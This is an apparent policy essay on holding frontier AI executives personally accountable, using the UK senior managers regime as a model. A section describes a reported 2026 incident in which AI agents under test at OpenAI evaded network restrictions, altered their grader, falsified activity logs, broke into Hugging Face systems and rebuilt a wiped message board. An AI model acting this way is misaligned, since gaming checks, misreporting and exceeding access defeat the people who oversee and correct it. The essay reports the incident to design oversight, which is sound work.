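Giorgos Tsetis, an investor in Anthropic and xAI, argued for personal liability in Fortune in October. In *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* (Tsetis, 2026), he argues that AI executives can make billions from risky decisions, while a fine falls on the company, which can treat it as "just another line item". The comparison with financial reporting supports him, because Pichai, Zuckerberg and Huang already sign for their companies' revenue figures under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but no federal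 law requires them to sign for the safety of an AI model.

Tsetis would penalise leaders who release systems they know to be seriously dangerous, underfund their safety teams, ignore those teams' warnings or hide problems from regulators and the public. He doesn't want to punish every failure, and he leaves open whether the penalties should be civil or criminal.

His main evidence is his experience running Nutrafol, which sells hair growth supplements. He writes that he knew what to test from a safety checklist, but that his personal liability made him worry about what the list had left out. An executive's account of his own diligence is weak evidence, as were the bankers' self-reports in the surveys. But the law in his industry is a good example of how far personal liability can go.

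US food and drug law can hold an executive criminally liable for a violation he neither ordered nor intended. In United States v. Park (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rodents in a Baltimore warehouse, even though he had delegated sanitation to others. The Court held that it was enough that he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem and failed to do so, although an executive who was powerless to act has a defence. He was fined $250, but later penalties have been harsher. Two executives of an Iowa egg producer received three-month prison sentences after a salmonella outbreak in 2010, although prosecutors did not show that they knew their eggs were contaminated.

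Tsetis asks for something milder, which weakens his argument that personal exposure makes leaders insist on hearing bad news early. Most of the conduct he would punish depends on what the leader knew, so an executive would be safer not hearing some of the bad news. The rule in Park and the UK's "reasonable steps" test largely avoid this problem, because ignorance alone is not an excuse under either.

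The choice of standard matters for the reported events before the Hugging Face incident. According to company emails described by The New York Times and summarised by Duball, OpenAI staff raised concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before the incident, and the company did not heed them. Executives had pushed for faster testing. Under Tsetis's standard, a court would first have to establish which executives had received the warnings. Under the UK test, it could also ask which executive should have received them, and a record of responsibilities would help to answer that question.

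Critics can object that executives have little notice under the law of what would count as a breach. Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", partly because it is unclear which laws apply to chatbots. Threatening someone with prison under such vague rules would be unfair, and might lead companies to hire more lawyers and write less down. The objection is strongest against criminal penalties for careless supervision and much weaker where an executive has lied to a regulator about a known danger, since nobody needs a technical standard to know that this is wrong.

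Tsetis acknowledges the more common worry that personal liability would stifle innovation, but replies that it helped his own company win customers' trust. This is plausible for a product that people choose to buy, but less reassuring for an AI developer whose rivals in other countries face no such liability.

### Senior managers in finance who use AI

UK banks and insurers use AI to assess loan applications, handle insurance claims and answer complaints. The SM&CR already covers these decisions, and the FCA and PRA have rejected a separate senior manager role for AI. In a briefing, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects attention to fall on the chief operating officer, who usually runs a firm's technology, and the chief risk officer, who runs its risk controls. Other senior managers remain responsible for AI used in their own areas. The head of insurance claims, for instance, could not avoid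 responsibility for a faulty claims tool by blaming the technology department.

The regulators' choice means that several managers may each assume another has tested the tool. But a separate AI manager would probably make this worse by giving the others someone to blame. The head of claims is also better placed than an AI specialist to notice that customers are receiving the wrong decisions.

It is harder to say what counts as a reasonable step. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee concluded that the FCA and PRA were not doing enough about the risks of AI. It asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how much assurance senior managers need before relying on AI and how existing consumer protection rules apply. The Committee had heard that some managers struggled to assess tools whose workings they could not see, and that fear of personal liability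 might be slowing the use of AI. A week after the Committee's report, the FCA opened the Mills Review, led by Sheldon Mills, into the long-term effects of AI on retail financial services. The FCA asked for evidence by 24 February and planned a public report later in the year.

Addleshaw Goddard illustrates the uncertainty with an example. A senior manager approves an AI tool that tested well. Advisers warn that it will sometimes behave unexpectedly, and the company adopts imperfect safeguards. The average time to deal with a customer falls from a month to two days, and 95 per cent of customers get the same result as before, but the other 5 per cent suffer serious harm. Addleshaw Goddard sees strong arguments that the manager is not "personally culpable", the test on which the FSA lost its case against John Pottage, but thinks the point is arguable.

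The answer should depend heavily on what the manager did after the launch. If the tool handles 1,000 cases a week, it fails about 50 customers a week. Suppose the manager has staff review a random sample of 60 results. The chance that the sample contains no failures is

0.95^60 ≈ 5%

so one week's review would very probably reveal the problem. The manager does not need to understand how the software works, only to have someone check what it decided. A manager who ordered such checks and suspended the tool would have a good defence, while one who looked only at the faster processing times would be in much the same position as a head of markets who looked only at a trader's profits. The sample helps less if harm takes years to appear, as it might with a pension recommendation.

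Carlos Abarca's fine over the TSB migration suggests that regulators would also expect managers to test a supplier's assurances. An AI developer's statement that its model is safe would deserve the same scrutiny, although a bank may not be able to inspect the developer's model.

None of this makes the developer's executives accountable. If a bank uses a frontier model carelessly, the SM&CR lets the FCA act against the bank's senior managers, but not against the head of research at the company that trained the model. The Treasury Committee wanted major AI and cloud providers brought under the Critical Third Parties Regime, which lets UK financial regulators oversee important suppliers. The regime would cover the providers' services to finance but would not make their executives senior managers under the SM&CR.

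A bank's managers also have an easier job in some respects than managers at a frontier AI developer. Detailed rules already describe how the bank must treat its customers, so a regulator can identify a breach. Most people harmed by a faulty AI tool are customers the bank can find and compensate, and the bank can go back to human staff while it repairs the tool. A frontier developer may harm people who have never used its product, in ways that no existing rule describes. Once it has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, it cannot recall the copies.

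## Whether a senior managers regime would work at frontier AI developers

The SM&CR relies on six things that UK finance already had or could easily supply:

- A bank needs a licence, and regulators can withdraw it.
- Regulators approve the people in the top jobs.
- Supervisors can look inside the bank and demand answers.
- Managers and regulators broadly agree on what reasonable steps look like.
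- A regulator can bar a manager from almost the whole industry.
- Losses usually grow slowly enough for a careful manager to stop them.

As of late 2026, frontier AI developers do not fully meet any of these conditions. Legislators could create licences, approvals and bans by passing a law. An agreed standard of care will take longer to develop, and the time available to correct a mistake depends partly on the technology.

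### Licences, approvals and bans

No company needs a licence to train a frontier model. The US government came closest to requiring one in June 2026, when it asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, with separate approval for each customer (Stan, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, 2026). That request covered one model, whereas a bank's licence covers the whole firm, so a regulator can threaten to revoke it over how managers run any part of the business.

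*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) gives good reasons to regulate companies rather than models. Developers update their models almost weekly, and rules written for one kind of model soon fail to cover the next. Few companies work at the frontier, so the state can keep track of them. Both points support a senior managers regime, since managers' jobs outlast any one model, though Ball proposes something different.

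A legislature could require approval of managers without licensing the company, by making it an offence to fill certain posts without a regulator's consent. The regulator would then need staff who can judge whether someone is fit to run AI research, and it would have to hire many of them from the companies it oversees.

The small number of frontier companies would make a ban easier to police. But most of the leading developers are American, so a ban would have little force unless the US imposed it. Someone barred in London could otherwise take a job in San Francisco. Even under a US ban, the person could invest in AI companies, advise them or move abroad.

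### What embedded evaluators can and cannot do

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, in a passage quoted in Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving this access to a team from the evaluation group METR. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

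The arrangement has already produced a public disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers. The redactions kept readers from checking much of METR's reasoning.

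METR's staff cannot stop a training run, block a release or discipline an executive. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) lists three features of bank supervision that Anthropic's plan leaves out. A bank cannot cut off its supervisor's funding, the supervisor has a known series of steps from a question to a warning to an order, and it can act, for example by freezing a product or requiring more capital.

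Gyges makes a harsher case. METR has about 35 employees and has disclosed that some of them have close social ties to staff at AI companies. It refuses cash from developers but accepts free use of their models. Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. Gyges goes too far in calling the comparison with bank supervisors a malicious lie, since METR has published findings that Anthropic would presumably have preferred to avoid. He also exaggerates when he writes that bank regulators send employees to prison for wrongdoing, since UK regulators have rarely managed this with senior people. He is right, though, that a company can dismiss a voluntary evaluator but not a regulator.

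Regulators with both access and legal powers can still fail. The French Banking Commission approved Société Générale's risk model while Jérôme Kerviel was hiding his trades. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the Swiss regulator FINMA expressed concerns about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest powers.

OpenAI's evaluators have less access than Anthropic's. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice but notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access, whereas each assessor gets only what its project needs. Apollo's team of six will stay four months, and Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.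 Many safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of the promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

One of OpenAI's restrictions on Apollo would make it much harder to hold executives accountable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm it. Conversations with staff are often the best way to find out which executive heard a warning. FCA investigators, by contrast, can require a bank's employees to answer questions.

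### Agreeing on reasonable steps

The FCA can compare a head of markets with other heads of markets, and it has published guidance on trading controls for years. AI developers are still working out how to test and contain their models. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) therefore recommends that regulators start with broad principles, watch closely how companies apply them, and write more specific rules as practice matures. The "reasonable steps" test is a broad principle, so it would suit an immature field better than a fixed checklist. But it would also leave more to the regulator's judgement, and Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators currently have limited expertise and information.

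US courts can find negligence even where an industry has not agreed on a standard, which answers an executive who might argue that there was no standard to breach. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio. Tugs commonly went without one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved.

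A regulator could use the same comparison to judge an AI executive. Suppose that pausing a set of tests for three days costs £5 million, and that an escape by the AI agents would do £500 million of damage. The pause is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of an escape by more than one percentage point. Nobody can estimate such a chance precisely, so close cases are hard to judge. But some precautions, such as keeping activity logs that the agents cannot edit, cost so little that the exact chance hardly matters.

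### Time to correct a mistake

A bank can end a rogue trader's losses by closing the positions, and Travis Klein's managers at Macquarie had 20 months to find his losses. Some AI failures also develop over weeks, but with others there is no time to intervene, because a developer cannot recall published model weights. A penalty does not help the people already harmed, so the threat of one has to change what an executive does before making a decision.

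Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers publish two figures for each new generation of models, showing how long it took to build and how long an independent team took to review it, with the scope of the review fixed in advance. Their concern is "review debt", which builds up when a company starts on the next model while serious questions about the last one are still open. They do not claim that the review must be faster than the build. Each developer would also state in advance which checks it must finish before starting the next model.

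A rule of this kind would make it easier to judge whether an executive had taken "reasonable steps". An executive who started the next training run with required checks unfinished would have to explain why, and a regulator could act before any harm occurred. Under the proposal, an independent body would define what counts as a complete review, but no such body exists yet. Until one does, the company would choose its own checks and could make them too weak to ever stop a training run.

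### An example: the break-in at Hugging Face

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing got past their network restrictions. They communicated across test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, altered the program that graded them, falsified their activity logs, and broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face. Nobody directed the individual steps. This account comes from Rosenbacke and colleagues' summary of findings by a scientific panel that the UN General Assembly set up.

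Engineers saw some of the unauthorised communication and internet access in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. At one point, OpenAI rebuilt the service the agents had been using and wiped their message board, but the agents built a new board within days of the tests restarting.

OpenAI was not required to draw up a responsibilities map like a UK bank's. The table shows how such a map might have divided the work, not what any real executive did.

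| Senior manager | Responsibility | Reasonable step after the signs in May |
|---|---|---|
| Head of research | Training and test runs | Pause the affected runs until someone explains how the agents reached the internet |
| Head of security | Network restrictions and reliable logs | Trace the traffic and search other runs for the same pattern |
| Chief risk officer | Independent challenge, with power to hold a run | Refuse to let tests resume without a written explanation |
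| Head of internal audit | Checking that the restrictions work | Start in May the kind of audit that explained the traffic in July |
| Chief executive | Time, staff and money for these checks | Delay the testing schedule if the others need longer |

A regulator using the UK's duty of responsibility would first have to show that OpenAI broke a rule. The case might fail at this step, because it is not clear that any rule in force in May required a developer to keep agents inside a test environment. A new regime would need such a rule, or a wider duty like Australia's, which does not depend on a breach by the company.

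The map would then help identify who was responsible. Without one, the head of research could say that network restrictions were a security matter, and the head of security could say that researchers decided when to run the tests.

Whether each manager took reasonable steps would depend on what they knew at the time. The traffic in May was ambiguous, and a tribunal should not judge it by what people knew in July. A manager who had someone trace it within days and received a plausible but wrong answer would have a good defence, as John Pottage did, but one who had it blocked and asked nothing more would not. The new message board was a much clearer sign, because anyone who heard about it knew the repair had failed.

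Anthropic's response suggests that a thorough search was feasible. After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic had not found these cases earlier, so an OpenAI manager could argue that such searches were not yet normal practice. The tugboat case suggests that this defence would be weak if the search took few resources.

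The SM&CR fits this incident fairly well because the agents, much like rogue traders, exceeded what their employer had authorised and falsified the records that would have revealed it. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest giving every agent a named owner, a stated purpose, limited permissions and an expiry date, and having a separate system record what it does, much as banks separate the back office from the front office. A named owner would have had a reason to pursue the traffic in May, though Société Générale's staff handled 74 alerts without finding Kerviel's fraud.

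### When the executive is the threat

The UK regime was designed for managers who fail to supervise their subordinates, and it is much less suited to a chief executive who orders a release despite serious warnings, hides test results from the authorities, or has a model trained to serve him personally. The statement of responsibilities would identify him as responsible, but the staff who are supposed to stop him work for him. At Barclays, for example, the security team twice tried to identify a whistleblower because the chief executive, Jes Staley, asked it to.

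A board can normally dismiss a chief executive, but a founder who controls most of the votes can replace the board, as Mark Zuckerberg can at Meta. OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him five days later, after most of the staff threatened to leave. A non-profit foundation controls OpenAI and could overrule the company's board, but according to the campaign page *OpenAI Report Card*, nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on that board.

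Anthropic has a trust that can elect a majority of its directors, and the trustees have no financial stake in the company. This is a better safeguard against a controlling founder, but the trustees would have to learn of the problem and be willing to act, and nobody has tested whether they would.

Banking law deals with controlling owners separately from the SM&CR. Anyone who wants to acquire 10 per cent or more of a UK bank needs the PRA's approval, which depends partly on their reputation. A senior managers regime for AI would need a similar check on owners. Otherwise a founder barred from the chief executive's job could appoint a loyal successor and keep giving orders as a shareholder.

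Fines would not deter a wealthy founder. Suppose a founder owns a stake worth £1 billion, and releasing a model before its safety tests are finished would raise the value of the stake by 1 per cent, or £10 million. If the founder faces a 5 per cent chance of a £5 million fine, then

Expected cost = 5% × £5 million = £0.25 million

If a founder stood to gain £10 million and faced a 5 per cent chance of a £5 million fine, the gain would be 40 times the expected fine of £250,000. Even if the fine were certain, the founder would come out £5 million ahead. At a 5 per cent chance, the fine would have to exceed £200 million to outweigh the gain.

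| Penalty | Expected cost at a 5% chance | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| £5 million fine | £0.25 million | Smaller than the gain even if certain |
| Ban, for a founder who would pay £500 million to keep the job | £25 million | The founder may keep control through their shares |
| Prison | Hard to express in money | Prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, so the chance may be well below 5% |

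A ban or a prison sentence could therefore deter a founder who cares mainly about money or position, but would not deter one who expects a powerful AI system to put them beyond the reach of the law. Safeguards against the second kind of founder have to make the act itself difficult.

**Whistleblower protection** helps because a chief executive usually needs other people to carry out an improper order. Some AI researchers are willing to speak out. Jacob Coxon, for example, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". But employees can only report what they see, and Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI already produces most of the code at major AI companies. As agents do more of the work, an executive will need fewer people to carry out an improper order, so fewer people will be in a position to report it. A report also achieves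 little unless it reaches someone with the power to intervene.

**Two-person authorisation** would prevent anyone from copying a model's weights, switching off its monitoring or starting a very large training run alone. The computer system should reject any such command that only one person has approved. If one executive in ten would go along with an improper order, two independent executives would both do so one time in a hundred. Two executives who owe their jobs to the same founder are not independent, so the real figure could be close to one in ten. The rule would work much better if the founder could not dismiss one of the two.

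**Outside approval** is the only one of these safeguards that a controlling founder could not remove, if it rests on law. Rosenbacke and colleagues would limit it to a short published list: starting a training run above a certain size, releasing a model above a certain level of capability, and letting agents operate outside a test environment. Officials could use this power to favour one company or to take control of a model themselves, so their proposal includes short emergency stops, fast appeals, and a published name and reason for every override.

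### Naming people, suing companies or licensing them

Rosenbacke and colleagues make the fullest case for personal responsibility. They want a named person to be responsible for every consequential decision, including those made long before a release, such as which incidents to class as minor. The company would record in advance who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. A later review would judge how the person made the decision, not its outcome. The other half of their plan is a supervisor with the power to stop a dangerous step.

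The SM&CR makes people responsible for parts of a business, while this plan makes them responsible for decisions. A decision record would be better evidence against an executive who overrode a warning. It would have been less useful in May 2026, when the likely failure was that nobody made any decision about the strange traffic. A developer needs someone responsible for each area as well as for each decision.

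The evidence for the plan is thin. The paper supports it with theory and 50 older practices, from juries to product recalls, and the authors accept that these are "principles, not proof". Three of the four also disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review.

Other writers would rather hold the company liable. Kierans and colleagues point to nuclear power, where an operator remains liable if a third party causes harm because the plant's security was inadequate. A company has far more money than any executive, and its insurers have a reason to examine its safety work. Company liability also avoids having to blame one person for a failure with many causes. But the damage from an AI system could exceed what its developer can pay. US law caps nuclear operators' liability because a severe accident could cost more than the industry can insure. Shareholders also bear the cost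 of company liability, even if the executive responsible has left the company rich.

Ball would let developers opt in to oversight by private bodies that the government authorises. A developer that met a higher standard of care would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. He thinks competing private bodies would adapt faster than a central regulator. They might also compete to be lenient, which he tries to prevent with safeguards. The plan would reduce the threat of lawsuits, so it would make sense for the private bodies to require developers to name accountable executives in return.

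Licensing appeals to those who want to stop harm before it happens. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei has called for mandatory testing and for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. Anthropic's policy framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would require developers to publish risk reports and hire an independent evaluator. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reported that Anthropic also wants a system for rating and assigning evaluators, so that companies cannot choose the most lenient. All these duties would fall on the developer.

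Blocking a model's release works even if the developer's executives cannot be deterred, but only if the government can evaluate models quickly enough. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US think tank, criticised a proposed framework in which a federal testing body, CAISI, would evaluate models before release but could not block them. A developer could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline, so an understaffed agency would provide little protection.

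Licensing, liability and a senior managers regime are compatible. A UK bank needs a licence, pays for the harm it causes and has senior managers who answer for their areas. Liability compensates victims and licensing can stop a model's release, but neither identifies which executive ignored a warning.

### Scapegoats, paperwork and lost talent

A company could appoint a safety chief with an impressive title but no power, then blame that person when something goes wrong. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a complex failure will not always trace to one person. The best protection against such scapegoating is to match responsibility with authority. A regulator can use the responsibilities map to check whether the safety chief can stop a release. If not, it should hold the person who can stop it responsible. The chief executive should also stay responsible for giving the safety chief enough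 staff and time.

Personal exposure can also lead people to choose whatever is easiest to defend. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients. An AI executive might cancel useful safety research because it involves dangerous capabilities, or hire lawyers to document every meeting. UK and Australian executives did complain about paperwork. To distinguish real challenge from records kept for show, Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest counting how many decisions changed after someone objected. A company could inflate that number, so a supervisor would have to check a sample.

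The fear that talented people will leave is harder to dismiss for AI than for banking. Researchers found little sign of such departures in Australia, but they interviewed people who had stayed. AI specialists can move to a country without such rules, and some could start their own companies. A regime that covered only the most senior posts would limit the losses, because ordinary researchers would face no new personal penalties, and the pay and influence of the senior posts would still attract candidates. Some people might prefer to work where they know who can stop a dangerous project.

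### What could start now and what needs a statute

Developers could adopt much of the regime's record-keeping without waiting for anyone else. Binding powers over them would need a contract or a law.

| Measure | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Publish the names of the executives responsible for research, security, risk and release | The company's decision |
| Record objections and reasons before each major decision | The company's decision |
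| Give every AI agent a named owner and an expiry date | The company's decision |
| Require two people to approve dangerous commands | The company's decision and changes to its systems |
| Defer executives' bonuses, and cancel them after serious failures | New employment contracts |
| Pay evaluators from a shared fund and let them stop listed actions | A contract among developers |
| Approve, fine or ban executives | A statute |
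| Compel documents and testimony | A statute |
| Vet controlling shareholders | A statute |

Publishing names and procedures would do a developer little harm, because it reveals nothing about how to build a model. Letting an outsider stop a training run could delay the developer by months while its rivals continue. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that such a contract take effect only once a set number of developers have signed, as many treaties do.

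A contract would still be weakest when it mattered most, because a developer facing an expensive stop could withdraw, restructure or move the work to another country, and a controlling founder could order it to do so. The proposal is therefore to use the contract to gain experience while legislators write the law.

That law could leave out certification, which UK regulators already propose to end, and cover only the ten or so most senior posts at each company. With six frontier developers, a regulator would need to approve about 60 people, compared with about 3,100 at UK banks and large investment firms.
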